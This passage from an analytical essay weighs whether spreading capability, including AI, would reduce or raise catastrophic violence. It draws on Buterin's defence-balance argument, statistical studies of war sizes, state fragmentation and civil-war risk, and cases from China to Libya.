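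Buterin adds the condition that defence must be easy, because decentralised and democratic societies thrive when it is. When defence is hard, he expects a period of Hobbes's war of all against all, and eventually rule by the strongest. That would be a hierarchy, probably harsher than those that spreading capability is meant to weaken. So where attack has the advantage, spreading capability could bring a great deal of violence and then leave power more concentrated than before. Buterin directs this warning at people on his own side who want to decentralise AI quickly and pay too little attention to defence. He thinks they may escape the dictator they fear, but will live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody who poses as a protector and never gives up the role.

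Buterin illustrates easy defence with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears in a city where sewage monitoring and home air testers can detect it, most buildings already filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Each case then leads to fewer than one new case, and the outbreak dies out within two months without a lockdown. In such a world Spencer's poisoner would fail. But people would have to install the filters and testers before the attack, while a model that helps the attacker can spread in an afternoon.

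Even Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if milder rules, such as legal liability, proved too weak. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. He calls this a stopgap because he thinks laptops will probably be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today.

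A balance also fails if one party pulls far ahead, as Buterin explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. If every AI improves at the same steady percentage rate, a 10 per cent lead remains a 10 per cent lead. But better AI may help to build better AI, so that the leader also grows faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rival's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, and that the leader starts 10 per cent ahead and grows at 11 per cent a year while the follower grows at 10 per cent. After nine years the follower is ten times as capable as it was and the leader a hundred times, so the leader is now eleven times as capable as the follower. Buterin's worst case is a single leap, such as a hundredfold increase in computing power, that lets whoever discovers it find every further improvement first and take over.

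In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Buterin counts the crowd as a danger alongside governments and corporations. According to Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026), an AI-written digest of a study group's discussion, he accepts that more capable individuals make the world more dangerous. To offset this, he wants communities to watch for attacks and trace who carried them out, using methods that anyone can verify. Members of the group objected that nuclear weapons and fighter jets remain in few hands whatever happens to software, and that a local warlord can be worse to live under than a distant government. The objection about warlords also applies to Buterin's remedy, because a community that can watch its members and punish attackers has some of the powers of a state, and someone has to stop it from abusing them.

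The spread of AI might also prompt governments to reverse it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) is sympathetic to the hope that people will enter the age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" rather than "corporate serfs", and reports that more than a hundred companies have signed a letter supporting open-weight models. However, it predicts that the first serious attack with an open model will frighten governments into a ban. A ban would be a milder outcome than the rise of a warlord, but it would end the spread of capability after the first disaster.

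### What would have to be true

AI would be comparable to Orwell's musket only if it were cheap to use in a fight and governments had no better way to counter it. Governments have far more chips, which makes this doubtful for now, except perhaps in hacking. Supporters of the argument would also have to show that weaker police states fight fewer large wars, and that spreading AI would not lead to barbarism, the other outcome Orwell thought possible.

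The argument from consent holds only if a government planning a war involving millions still needs millions of willing people after buying all the machines it can. The key measure is therefore the share of fighting and arms production done by machines. The argument also requires people to use their new independence to refuse to take part. In the wars with good data, people more often served and gained the vote in return.

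Of the three arguments, the one from balance has the most demanding conditions. Defence has to be cheaper than attack in every field where an attack could kill a million people, because one weak field is enough for a catastrophe. The defences have to be in place before the means of attack spread, and no leader's advantage can be allowed to grow without limit. But if these conditions hold, this is the only argument that offers any protection against a small group that wants to kill rather than rule, since such a group would not be stopped by people refusing to enlist or owning muskets.

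## Who has killed more people, states or small groups?

Counts of war deaths mostly support the third step of the thesis, that large hierarchies make the worst wars possible. The largest wars have been between states, and governments have carried out the largest massacres. But civil wars have killed slightly more people in battle since 1946 than wars between states, and some of the deadliest conflicts in history began as rebellions.

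### Wars between states and wars within them

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares wars between states with civil wars, in which a state fights an armed group. It uses the Correlates of War, a standard catalogue that goes back to the nineteenth century. The 38 wars between states listed since 1946 lasted an average of 2.1 years and caused an average of 93,334 battle deaths. The 191 civil wars lasted longer, an average of 3.5 years, but caused fewer battle deaths, an average of 20,858.

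The average war between states was therefore about four and a half times as deadly as the average civil war. But there were five times as many civil wars, so civil wars killed slightly more people in battle overall, about 4.0 million against 3.5 million. This comparison depends heavily on the starting date, because the count begins just after the Second World War. That war killed 16.6 million people in battle according to the same catalogue, more than twice as many as all 229 later wars combined.

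Every civil war has a government on one side, and governments caused many of those 4.0 million deaths. Counts of battle deaths also leave out civilians who died in massacres or from hunger and disease. In some civil wars, these civilians far outnumbered the dead fighters.

### How a war becomes large

A war can become large by starting with heavy fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating. Clauset and colleagues compared these explanations using yearly estimates of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They described each war by its deaths in the first year and a series of escalation factors, written λ:

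next year's deaths = λ × this year's deaths

A war escalates when λ, the ratio of one year's deaths to the previous year's, is above 1, and subsides when λ is below 1. Suppose a war kills 5,000 people in its first year and λ is 2, 3 and 0.5 over the next three years. The later tolls are then 10,000, 30,000 and 15,000, which brings the total to 60,000, compared with 20,000 if the fighting had stayed at its first-year level. Because these ratios multiply, two years of escalation can lead to more deaths than decades of low-level fighting. Ethiopia's conflict with Oromo rebels killed about 650 people in 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million between 1946 and 1949.

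In any year, a civil war or a war between states had about a 10 per cent chance of roughly doubling in intensity and about a 1 per cent chance of growing tenfold or more, and falls were about as likely as rises. But once a civil war was killing more than about 500 people a year, its death toll tended to fall the next year, and this tendency was stronger in larger civil wars. Even very large wars between states were as likely to grow as to shrink.

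Clauset and colleagues then simulated civil wars by drawing durations, first-year deaths and escalation factors at random from the historical record. The sizes of the simulated wars closely matched those of real wars. When they left escalation out, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

The finding about wars between states is less certain. It relies on 97 year-to-year changes in 18 wars, compared with 1,415 changes in 188 civil wars, so a modest tendency to subside could have gone unnoticed. For lack of data, Clauset and colleagues adapted the civil-war model by multiplying first-year deaths by 20, using the shorter durations of wars between states and removing the brake on large wars. The resulting war sizes came close to the real ones. This shows that escalation without a brake can produce a world war, but it doesn't prove that it did. In the study,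 published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, they call such escalation "a plausible mechanism".

They suggest several reasons why large civil wars subside, but did not test them. A civil war usually draws on the population of one country, while wars between states can spread through alliances. Rebels also cannot tax and conscript as a state can. Foreign support may weaken these limits, as in Afghanistan, where the United States supplied the rebels and just under a million people died in battle between 1979 and 1992.

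Even with the brake, the size of a civil war is very hard to predict. For an imaginary civil war starting in 2025, the model's most common result was around 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and around 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria, but most of the simulated wars had between 1,000 and a million.

### Why a few wars account for most of the deaths

In the 1940s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law. This is a heavy-tailed distribution in which every tenfold increase in size makes a war rarer by the same factor. Clauset (2020), in *On the Frequency and Severity of Interstate Wars*, tested the idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and the fitted exponent is 1.53. That exponent describes how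 quickly the likelihood of each particular size falls. Adding up all the larger sizes lowers it by 1, so the chance that one of these wars kills more than x people is

P(more than x) = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

About 7 per cent of these wars pass a million battle deaths, since a million is about 142 times 7,061 and 142^(−0.53) is about 0.07. About 2 per cent pass ten million. With the exponent's margin of error of ±0.07, the ranges are 5 to 10 per cent for a million deaths and 1 to 4 per cent for ten million.

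Each tenfold increase in size makes a war only about 3.4 times rarer. Larger wars therefore contribute more deaths in total even though there are fewer of them. The formula gives these averages for every 100 wars above the threshold:

| Battle deaths in the war | Wars | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 to 70,000 | 70 | 1.6 million |
| 70,000 to 700,000 | 21 | 4.6 million |
| 700,000 to 7 million | 6 | 13.5 million |
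| 7 million to 70 million | 2 | 40 million |

The two largest wars kill about twice as many people as the other 97 combined. The formula also implies that slightly fewer than one war in 100 would exceed 70 million battle deaths, which no war has done. Clauset illustrates this kind of distribution with an imaginary America where heights follow a power law but the average stays at 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

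A long quiet period is weak evidence that the risk of large wars has fallen. Clauset counted any war with at least 26,625 battle deaths as large. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. But when he simulated a world in which the risk never changed, 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. If the risk has stayed the same, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century. Clauset estimates that the quiet would have to last until about 2100 before anyone could be confident that the risk had fallen.

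### Mass armies after 1789

The size of wars does seem to have changed once. *Testing Clausewitz* (Cederman, Warren and Sornette, 2011) lists 118 wars since 1495 in which at least one major power fought. The two world wars account for about 70 per cent of the battle deaths on the list. The paper also fits a power law, whose exponent describes the chance that a war exceeds a given size and so corresponds to Clauset's 0.53. The exponent was 0.65 for wars before 1789 and 0.35 afterwards, which means that very large wars became less rare.

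These exponents imply that before 1789, a war with at least 10,000 battle deaths had about a 5 per cent chance of passing a million, and that afterwards the chance was about 20 per cent. The list gives similar results. Before 1789, 53 wars reached 10,000 deaths, and only the Thirty Years' War and the War of the Spanish Succession passed a million. After 1789, 19 wars reached 10,000, and five passed a million: the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Four of those five began after 1823, and Clauset's formula predicts between three and four wars of that size among his 51.

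Cederman and colleagues attribute the change to nationalism and mass mobilisation. Until the late eighteenth century, kings mostly fought with professional soldiers and mercenaries. Revolutionary France claimed to govern in the name of the nation and could call on its citizens to fight. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who fought against Napoleon, wrote that war had again become the business of the people.

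In a war between two such states, each state's mobilisation makes it easier for the other to persuade its own people to join up. Cederman and colleagues put this into an equation:

dS₁/dt = g × (S₁/N₁)^b × (S₂/N₂)^c

Here S is the number of soldiers a state has mobilised, N is its population and g is a constant. The exponent b measures how a state's own mobilisation affects its further recruitment, and c measures how its enemy's mobilisation affects it. The other state has a matching equation. If b + c is greater than 1, mobilisation in both states speeds up until something stops it. If war can break out at any moment and deaths are proportional to soldiers, the sizes of wars then follow a power law with an exponent of b + c − 1. The change from 0.65 to 0.35 means b + c fell from 1.65 to 1.35. A smaller sum makes mobilisation faster because S/N is less than 1. If each state has 1 per cent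 of its people under arms, they recruit about four times as fast after the change.

The equation shows that this feedback could explain the data, but direct evidence for it is limited. The records give army sizes only by year, so we can't tell which state moved first within a year. Cederman and colleagues did find that army sizes across states followed a power law in 1917 and 1945, at the peaks of the two world wars, but not in the peacetime years of 1910 and 1938.

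They also tested other explanations. The change remained when they divided each war's deaths by the world's population, and when they divided them by income per person, their stand-in for technology. The second check is weaker, because income per person is a poor measure of how well weapons kill. The timing is better evidence against a technological cause, because the change came between 1770 and 1810, and historians usually date industry's main effect on warfare to the late nineteenth century. Industry probably made later wars larger, since Onorato and colleagues found that railways made mass armies practical.

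This supports the thesis on its most important historical point, because the largest wars came from states that could mobilise whole populations. But it also suggests that empowering individuals may not weaken states. The French Revolution moved authority from a king to the people, and over the following century states gave their citizens rights, schools and eventually welfare. Cederman and colleagues argue that these gains made citizens more loyal and easier to tax and recruit, which allowed governments to fight larger wars.

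### The deaths of 2025

In 2025, the most recent year with figures, a few conflicts accounted for much of the killing. Uppsala University counted about 244,600 deaths from organised violence that year. About 153,000 were battle deaths in conflicts that involved a state, most of them in Russia's war in Ukraine. Conflicts between non-state armed groups killed about 14,500 people, and one-sided violence killed about 76,500 civilians. Rustad reports that governments killed almost 5,900 of those civilians, so armed groups killed more than 70,000, mostly in Sudan.

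| Violence in 2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Russia's war in Ukraine | 94,700 |
| Other conflicts involving a state | about 58,000 |
| Conflicts between armed groups | about 14,500 |
| Armed groups killing civilians | about 70,600 |
| Governments killing civilians | about 5,900 |

Armed groups on their own therefore killed about 85,000 people, nearly as many as died in the war between Russia and Ukraine. This is the strongest recent evidence against the idea that only states kill on a large scale. But one group was responsible for most of those deaths. In October 2025 the paramilitary Sudan Founding Alliance captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur and massacred tens of thousands of civilians, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The alliance is a small actor under this report's definition because it does not govern a state, but it is an army with commanders that can besiege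 and capture a city, unlike a cell or a lone attacker.

One massacre can sharply change the death toll from one year to the next. Rustad's count of deaths from one-sided violence rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, mainly because of Sudan, where an armed group carried out the worst killing of civilians since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Also in 2025, the number of conflicts between states rose from four to eight, the most since 1946.

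Other counts differ. *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports about 238,000 conflict-related deaths in 2025 and only six conflicts between states. That total is about 4 per cent lower than the year before, whereas PRIO, which uses Uppsala's data, reports a rise from 188,000 to 245,000. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (2026), which draws on a survey of Uppsala's data coders, also warns that the reports behind such counts are probably biased by an unknown amount. A change of a few per cent in a single year therefore means little, though El Fasher and Ukraine remain large events despite these doubts.

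### Governments that kill their own people

In some of the worst mass killings of the twentieth century, governments killed unarmed people they ruled. Adding these deaths to the battle deaths makes the number of people killed by states much higher.

The best-known estimate of killings by governments is by the American political scientist Rudolph Rummel. In *Death by Government* (1994) he estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle. He attributed about 62 million to the Soviet Union, 35 million to communist China and 21 million to Nazi Germany. He later raised the total for the whole century to 262 million, partly because he came to count China's famine after 1958 as murder.

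Historians have criticised these numbers heavily. Rummel worked from other people's published estimates, so exaggerated ones could raise his figures. The historian Tomislav Dulić found that his estimate for communist Yugoslavia relied on inflated sources. After the Soviet archives opened, historians found records of roughly 800,000 executions and about 1.7 million deaths in camps under Stalin. They add deaths during deportations and several million from famine, but most of their totals are still far below Rummel's 62 million. Historians also dispute whether famine deaths count as killing, which may depend on whether a government intended people to starve, caused the famine through reckless policy or failed to help.

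These corrections weaken Rummel's total more than his general conclusion. A quarter of his first estimate would still be about 42 million deaths, roughly as many as he thought had died in battle. The Nazi state alone murdered about six million Jews. No insurgent or terrorist group that did not control a state has killed a comparable number of people.

Rummel argued that governments kill more when their power is more absolute, and that democracies kill far fewer of their own people. Supporters of the thesis can use this to argue against concentrated power, but Rummel recommended democracy, in which elections and courts restrain a government that can still police its territory. His findings support limiting states much more than they support making them weak.

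### Rebels who built states

Two Chinese wars are the most serious counterexamples to the claim that only wars between states become catastrophic. The Taiping Rebellion began in 1850 under Hong Xiuquan, a failed candidate for the imperial civil service who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. By the time government forces defeated it in 1864, 20 to 30 million people had died by common estimates, more than in the First World War. Most died from famine and disease. These numbers are rough because nobody kept reliable records across the affected provinces. The Chinese civil war killed over a million people in battle in its last four years alone.

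Both cases show that a small group can set off a catastrophe without starting out as a state, but in both, the rebels built something very like one before the killing reached its full scale. The Taiping captured Nanjing in 1853, made it their capital, and ran an army and a government from it. The Chinese communists taxed, recruited and governed across large areas before they won. Clauset and colleagues likewise expect more potential for escalation in the Chinese and American civil wars because the rebels could act somewhat like a state.

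Cambodia's Khmer Rouge killed far more people after taking control of the state than it had as a rebel group. It captured the capital in 1975, and in the less than four years that it governed, about 1.7 million of the country's roughly eight million people died from execution, hunger and forced labour.

About half of the wars between states pass 7,061 battle deaths, and about 7 per cent of those pass a million, so roughly one war between states in 26 becomes a catastrophe on battle deaths alone. Clauset and colleagues describe only one civil war since 1946, China's, as passing a million. If it is the only one among the 191 civil wars, a civil war has been about seven times less likely to become a catastrophe than a war between states. On these rough figures, weakening states would reduce the number of catastrophes as long as it caused fewer than about seven extra civil wars for each war between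 states that it prevented. Counting deaths from famine and massacre would lower the break-even number of civil wars, because they make up a large share of the deaths in many civil wars. These figures don't show whether weaker states would lead to that many more civil wars.

### If weapons change

These records describe killing with the weapons and organisations of their time. Nearly everyone who killed on the largest scale needed many helpers, such as soldiers, guards, clerks and drivers, and a large hierarchy was the most effective way to organise them. The past is almost no guide to the danger from an individual who could kill a million people with a few laboratory tools.

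Clauset found that the sizes of wars between states fit the same power law from 1823 to 2003, although the period began with muskets and ended with nuclear missiles. He calls this stability a mystery. It is weak evidence that weapons hardly matter, because his test could easily miss a real change. The tail of the distribution contains only 51 wars, and he estimates that it would take about a century of unusual peace to detect a fall in the risk.

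New technology may also weaken the brake on large civil wars, depending on why the brake exists. If these wars subside because one country has only so many people to fight and die, better software for the rebels will change little. If they subside because rebels run out of recruits, money or skilled organisers, AI could ease at least some of those shortages, and cheap drones might replace some of the recruits. SIPRI says that armed forces and groups now routinely use drone swarms and AI-assisted targeting. An insurgency that could keep escalating like a state would be more dangerous than the civil wars on record, even without a weapon of mass destruction. The yearly data that Clauset and colleagues used end in 2008, before any of these tools were in common use, so their results cannot show whether the brake still works.

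## Do fragmented or weak states bring more war?

Fragmentation would break even if it caused about seven extra civil wars for each war between states it prevented, so the thesis depends on how fragmentation affects both kinds of war.

Fragmentation can mean that a region is divided into many small states, each in firm control of its own land, or that a state has lost control of its land to militias, clans or rebels. The two need not go together, since Luxembourg is small and strong while the Democratic Republic of Congo is huge and weak.

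### Many small countries or one large one

Dividing a region among more states adds governments that can fight one another. It also puts each capital closer to the people it governs, which may make rebellion harder. Adamson, in *Violence and the Geographic Concentration of Political Power*, studied the net effect in Africa, and a later version of the work includes a model of it. At each place, N governments and one local group compete for a prize worth R, and each has its own cost of fighting. The total fighting effort is

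effort = N × R / (sum of all the contestants' costs)

In theory, splitting a country can raise or lower the amount of fighting. In an invented example, a government and rebels fight over a prize worth 12 in a remote province. Each unit of effort costs the government 1 and the rebels 0.5, because the capital is far away. Total effort is 12/1.5, or 8. If the country splits in two and both governments want the province, each with a cost of 1, total effort rises to 24/2.5, or 9.6. But if one of the new capitals is close enough to raise the rebels' cost to 1.8, total effort falls to 24/3.8, or about 6.3.

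Africa is a good place to study this question because European powers drew most of its borders with little regard for the people living there, so recent violence did not determine where the borders run. Adamson divided the continent into about 477,000 small cells and measured how concentrated the land was among countries in a window of about 160,000 square kilometres around each cell. The index is the sum of the squares of the countries' shares. A window with 10 per cent of its land in Nigeria, 48 per cent in Cameroon and 42 per cent in Chad scores 0.01 + 0.23 + 0.18, or about 0.42, and a window inside a single country scores 1.

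Deaths from political violence between 1989 and 2014 were highest where many small countries met. They were lower where fewer, larger countries held the territory, though the decline slowed as concentration increased, and deaths rose again where one large country held nearly all of it. This pattern appeared in two separate conflict datasets and remained after Adamson controlled for population, oil, diamonds, terrain, ethnic make-up and distance from the border and the capital. Areas under one country look worse in the dataset weighted more towards internal conflict, which fits the idea that large countries have fewer border wars but more rebellions.

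The main threat to this result is that places with low scores are nearly always borderlands, where smugglers and rebels can slip across a frontier. Adamson's controls deal with part of that problem. A harder problem is that the study compares places rather than tracking countries as they break up, so it may miss deaths caused by the break-up itself. Still, the curve partly supports both sides. A little more division might make a region dominated by one country less violent, but it would probably make a region already split among many small states more violent.

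In *The Incredible Shrinking State*, Lake and O'Mahony (2004) found that the average size of states nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876, then shrank over the twentieth century. They reasoned that larger territories are more valuable prizes, so states should fight over territory more when the average state is large. In *Territory and war* (Lake and O'Mahony, 2006), they report relatively strong support for this worldwide, region by region, and in the issues that states fought about.

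But that is one rise and one fall, and much else changed in the meantime, including trade, nuclear weapons and the legal ban on conquest. The two deadliest wars on record also came during the century when states were shrinking, so even if smaller states fight less often, their worst wars may not be smaller.

Having more states also creates more pairs that could fight. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 193 states form 18,528, although most of those pairs are too far apart or too weak to go to war. The economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf claimed that wars between states were becoming more frequent. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) replied that this was probably an artefact of how Harrison and Wolf had used their data, and that such wars were becoming rarer. If Gleditsch and Pickering are right, the risk per pair has fallen fast enough to outweigh the growth in the number of pairs.

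*Democracy, Hegemony, and War* (Adamson and Koyama, 2017) covers 908 battles fought around the Mediterranean between 600 and 30 BCE. There were more battles when a few empires held more of the land. As Rome rose, battles that did not involve it became less common, but Rome itself fought more. Ancient historians wrote mostly about large powers, so the small wars of fragmented periods are the most likely to be missing from the data.

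### An empire's rare disasters

China and Europe offer the longest available comparison between a unified region and a divided one. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, count 37 states in Europe in the year 600 and 114 by 1300. A single authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800.

Europeans fought one another more often, but China's wars were deadlier. Before 1750, five wars in China each killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe, according to the estimates Ko and colleagues use. During the Mongol invasions, between 1223 and 1292, China's population fell by roughly 30 million, or about a third. The fall of the Mongols' Yuan dynasty may have reduced it by up to another quarter. After Rome fell, the Black Death caused Europe's only continent-wide population collapse.

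Ko and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which an army gets weaker the further it is from its capital. An empire needs to defend only enough of its people to avoid a revolution, so it spends little on its army and taxes lightly. By 1750 Europeans paid several times as much tax per head as the Chinese, measured in silver. Rival states have to arm against one another, which is wasteful in peacetime, but an invader then meets several armies and overruns less of the continent.

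This is the best historical evidence for the thesis, because it concerns the size of the worst disasters, and the divided region had fewer of them. Two things make it difficult to apply. The great Chinese wars killed so many people because an empire collapsed or nearly did, and famine and disease followed, so they also show what can happen when a large state fails. And the form of division that protected Europe did not last, because its many principalities merged into the nation states that fought the world wars.

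*States and Wars* (Ma and Chen, 2020) counts 30 Chinese states at the start of the period from 770 to 221 BCE. The wars among them grew more intense until Qin conquered the rest. Ma and Chen criticise Ko and colleagues for leaving out such periods, when Chinese states threatened each other from several directions much as European states did. Their own data, which run from 221 BCE to 1911, suggest that wars between China's settled states entrenched division, while internal rebellions and wars with the nomads of the steppe strengthened unity. Because war also affected whether China was unified, a simple comparison of unified and divided periods can't isolate the effect of unity on war.

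The death tolls are also very uncertain. Europe had no empire-wide population register, and China's official registers missed many people when the state was failing. They show the population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million in the third century, after the Han dynasty collapsed, but a modern estimate puts it at 23 million late in that century.

### Did people without states kill more?

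A stronger claim in favour of states is that people who lived without them were far more violent. Pinker is the best-known supporter of this view, which rests largely on the share of each society that died in war. That share tends to be higher in small societies.

In 2017 the anthropologist Rahul Oka and colleagues argued that the difference is mostly a matter of scale. They related the size of a society's war party or army (W) to its population (P), and the number of casualties (C) to the size of that force:

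W = a × P^X

C = b × W^Y

Oka and colleagues found that as a population grows, a smaller share of its people fight, but casualties per fighter rise with the size of the force. Suppose, with invented exponents, that the number of fighters scales with population to the power 0.7 and casualties scale with the number of fighters to the power 1.2. A society with ten times the population then fields about five times as many fighters and suffers about 6.9 times as many casualties, so it loses more people but a smaller share of its population. After accounting for scale, the team found no significant difference between small-scale societies and modern states that were fighting or conscripting, although the small societies varied more. Golitko, a member of the team, told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that the relative size of conflicts seems not to have changed much after accounting for population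 growth.

If those invented exponents held and each society fought one war, ten societies of 100,000 people would together lose about 45 per cent more people than one society of a million, though none of their wars would be as large. Fragmentation could therefore raise total losses while lowering the maximum from a single war, as the thesis requires. But the equations describe only the size of a war once it starts, and the claim that states brought peace also depends on how often stateless people fought. Records of small societies are also patchy, and a raid that killed nobody rarely leaves a trace.

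*Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* reports a similar result about cruelty, using a sample of many cultures. A society's complexity, including whether it had rulers and officials, did little to predict whether its fighters spared enemy civilians.

### Weak states and civil war

Modern civil wars are much better documented. Fearon and Laitin's *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) covers 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and counts 127 civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people. It estimates how the odds of a new civil war in a country in a given year depended on the country's characteristics the year before.

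Fearon and Laitin found that poverty was among the strongest predictors of civil war. A country with 1,000 dollars less income per person had 41 per cent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. With other features at typical values, the chance of a civil war over a decade was 18 per cent for a country poorer than nine in ten others, 11 per cent for a country in the middle, and 1 per cent for one richer than nine in ten. After allowing for income, neither ethnic and religious diversity nor democracy made a clear difference.

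| Feature | Estimated effect on the risk of civil war |
|---|---|
| First two years of independence | 5.25 times the odds |
| Change in form of government in the past three years | 67 per cent higher odds |
| Mix of democratic and autocratic rule, against full autocracy | 68 per cent higher odds |
| Oil exporter | 21 instead of 10 per cent per decade |
| Half the country mountainous, against none | 13.2 instead of 6.5 per cent per decade |
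| Population of 56.3 million, against 1.4 million | 16.4 instead of 6.4 per cent per decade |

Fearon and Laitin think most of these features matter because they make rebels hard to catch, an interpretation they call "more Hobbesian than economic". Rebels are nearly always weaker than the government at first, and a competent police force that knew who and where they were could destroy them. Rebels survive by hiding in mountains or among villagers, whom they can threaten because they know who talks to the authorities. A poor government has few roads, badly paid soldiers and little idea of what happens in the countryside. Its troops often attack villagers at random, which drives people to the rebels. Under those conditions, 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas can keep a long and destructive war going.

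The main weakness of Fearon and Laitin's study is that income may not measure the strength of the state. Poor countries also have many young men with no better option than joining a rebellion, and the data can't cleanly separate the two explanations. *Civil War* (Blattman and Miguel, 2009), a review of the wider field, treats the link between poverty and civil war as solid but the reasons for it as unsettled. When Fearon and Laitin compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of income shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though it held up when they measured income in proportional terms.

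Other evidence suggests that a strong protector prevents civil wars. Until about 1990, France was ready to send troops to defend the governments of its former colonies south of the Sahara. Those 16 countries had three new civil wars before 1990, or 0.65 per 100 country-years. The region's 25 other countries had 17, or 2.4 per 100. Former French colonies elsewhere were no more peaceful than average, which makes it less likely that other effects of French rule explain the difference.

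The population estimates also imply that splitting a country into smaller ones would raise the expected number of civil wars. Suppose a country of 56 million people split into 40 countries of 1.4 million. Each would be safer than the old country, with a 6.4 per cent chance of a civil war per decade, but the expected total would rise from about 0.16 civil wars a decade to about 2.6. The total rises because risk grows much more slowly than population. The new countries would also pass through the dangerous first two years of independence.

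That calculation relies on comparing large and small countries that already exist. Fearon and Laitin found no sign that a country's risk rose as its own population grew. *Population and Civil War* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson, 2017) found evidence that it did, using the new medicines and public health measures of the 1940s. These raised populations most in the countries where infectious diseases had been deadliest, and those countries had more social conflict over the next 40 years. Neither study covered countries splitting up, though Fearon and Laitin warn that international support for partition would encourage rebels by raising what they could hope to win.

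### More civil wars, but not larger ones

A weak state makes civil war more likely, but it does not seem to make the fighting deadlier. *Explaining the Severity of Civil Wars* (Lacina 2006) compared 114 civil wars between 1946 and 2002. The median war killed about 10,500 people in battle, and the average was almost six times higher. Neither income per person nor military spending per soldier predicted how many people died. Wars that began during the Cold War, when outside powers armed both governments and rebels, killed about 1.8 times as many people as later ones. Wars in democracies killed less than half as many people as wars elsewhere.

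Lacina suggests that state weakness has opposing effects on a war. Rebels are more likely to match a weak state in strength, which prolongs the war, but neither side can field aircraft, heavy artillery or large disciplined units. Where the state has collapsed altogether, the fighting tends to become looting and warlordism, with more hunger than sustained combat.

Battle deaths leave out deaths from hunger. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* compares 193 countries from 1990 to 2017. Countries at war had about 55 battle deaths a year per 100,000 people, but their overall civilian death rate was 1,355 per 100,000, against 962 in countries without conflict. That gap is about seven times the battle deaths. Much of it must exist because countries at war are poorer to begin with, so war cannot have caused all of it.

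These numbers allow a rough test of the trade-off between civil wars and wars between states, using a fall in income to represent a general weakening of states. If all 161 countries fell from the middle of the income range to the bottom tenth, the risk of civil war per decade would rise from 11 to 18 per cent, which means about 11 extra civil wars a decade. Fearon and Laitin count 25 wars between states in 55 years, or about 4.5 a decade. At a break-even of seven civil wars for each war between states, weakening states would have to prevent 1.6 of those 4.5, or roughly a third, to make up for the extra civil wars. If counting famine and massacre lowered the break-even to two, even ending all wars between states would not make up for them.

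Weakness probably does not prevent wars between states either, since a weak country can draw its neighbours in. Uganda, Rwanda and Burundi helped rebels overthrow the Congolese dictator Mobutu Sese Seko in 1997, and when the new president broke with his backers, several African armies fought in Congo. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that 5.4 million more people died between 1998 and 2007 than would have died in peacetime, mostly from disease and hunger. Critics think the true figure is far lower, because the estimate assumed that Congo had been healthier before the war than it was. Even a fifth of the estimate would be more than a million deaths, in a large country with one of the weakest states in the world.

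### Fear after a state collapses

In 1993 the political scientist Barry Posen used the security dilemma, an existing idea from international relations, to suggest why people who have lived side by side may start fighting when their state disappears. In a security dilemma, one state arms for its own protection and frightens its neighbours into arming too. Posen argued that the same thing could happen between ethnic groups in countries that had just broken up.

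When the police and the army stop protecting everyone, each group has to protect itself, and this can start a war that nobody wanted at first. A militia that can defend a village can also attack the next one. The neighbours cannot tell which it intends, and they tend to judge by the worst episode in their shared history. Where groups live in scattered pockets, defence is difficult and a surprise attack can drive out a whole community. Groups that seized more of the old army's weapons than others also have reason to strike before the rest catch up.

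Posen compared the Serbs and Croats, who went to war in 1991, with Russia and Ukraine, which did not fight at the time. He attributed the difference partly to the nuclear weapons on Ukrainian soil. Two cases cannot show how often fear leads to war. It is also hard to tell whether a leader is acting from fear or greed, because one who wants a neighbour's land will claim to be afraid.

Libya illustrates this well because a single uprising removed most of the state. It began in February 2011, and by October the rebels, supported by NATO aircraft, had killed the dictator Muammar Gaddafi. The rebels had fought as separate militias from towns such as Misrata and Zintan, and they kept their weapons. The new government had no army able to disarm them, so it put them on its payroll, and several times as many men signed up as had fought. Fighters from Misrata drove out the people of neighbouring Tawergha,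 whom they accused of siding with Gaddafi, and kept tens of thousands from returning for years.

Libyans voted peacefully in 2012, but by 2014 rival coalitions of militias were fighting over Tripoli and Benghazi, and the country had two parliaments. In 2019 the commander Khalifa Haftar, who controlled the east, attacked Tripoli. Russian mercenaries and the United Arab Emirates helped him, and Turkey helped his opponents. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in October 2020, but the country remained divided.

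Fearon and Laitin's estimates implied a higher risk of civil war in Libya. The country exported oil, its form of government had just changed, and it now had a mixture of weak elected bodies and armed factions. By their figures, a recent change of government and a mixed system like this together nearly triple the odds of a civil war in any year.

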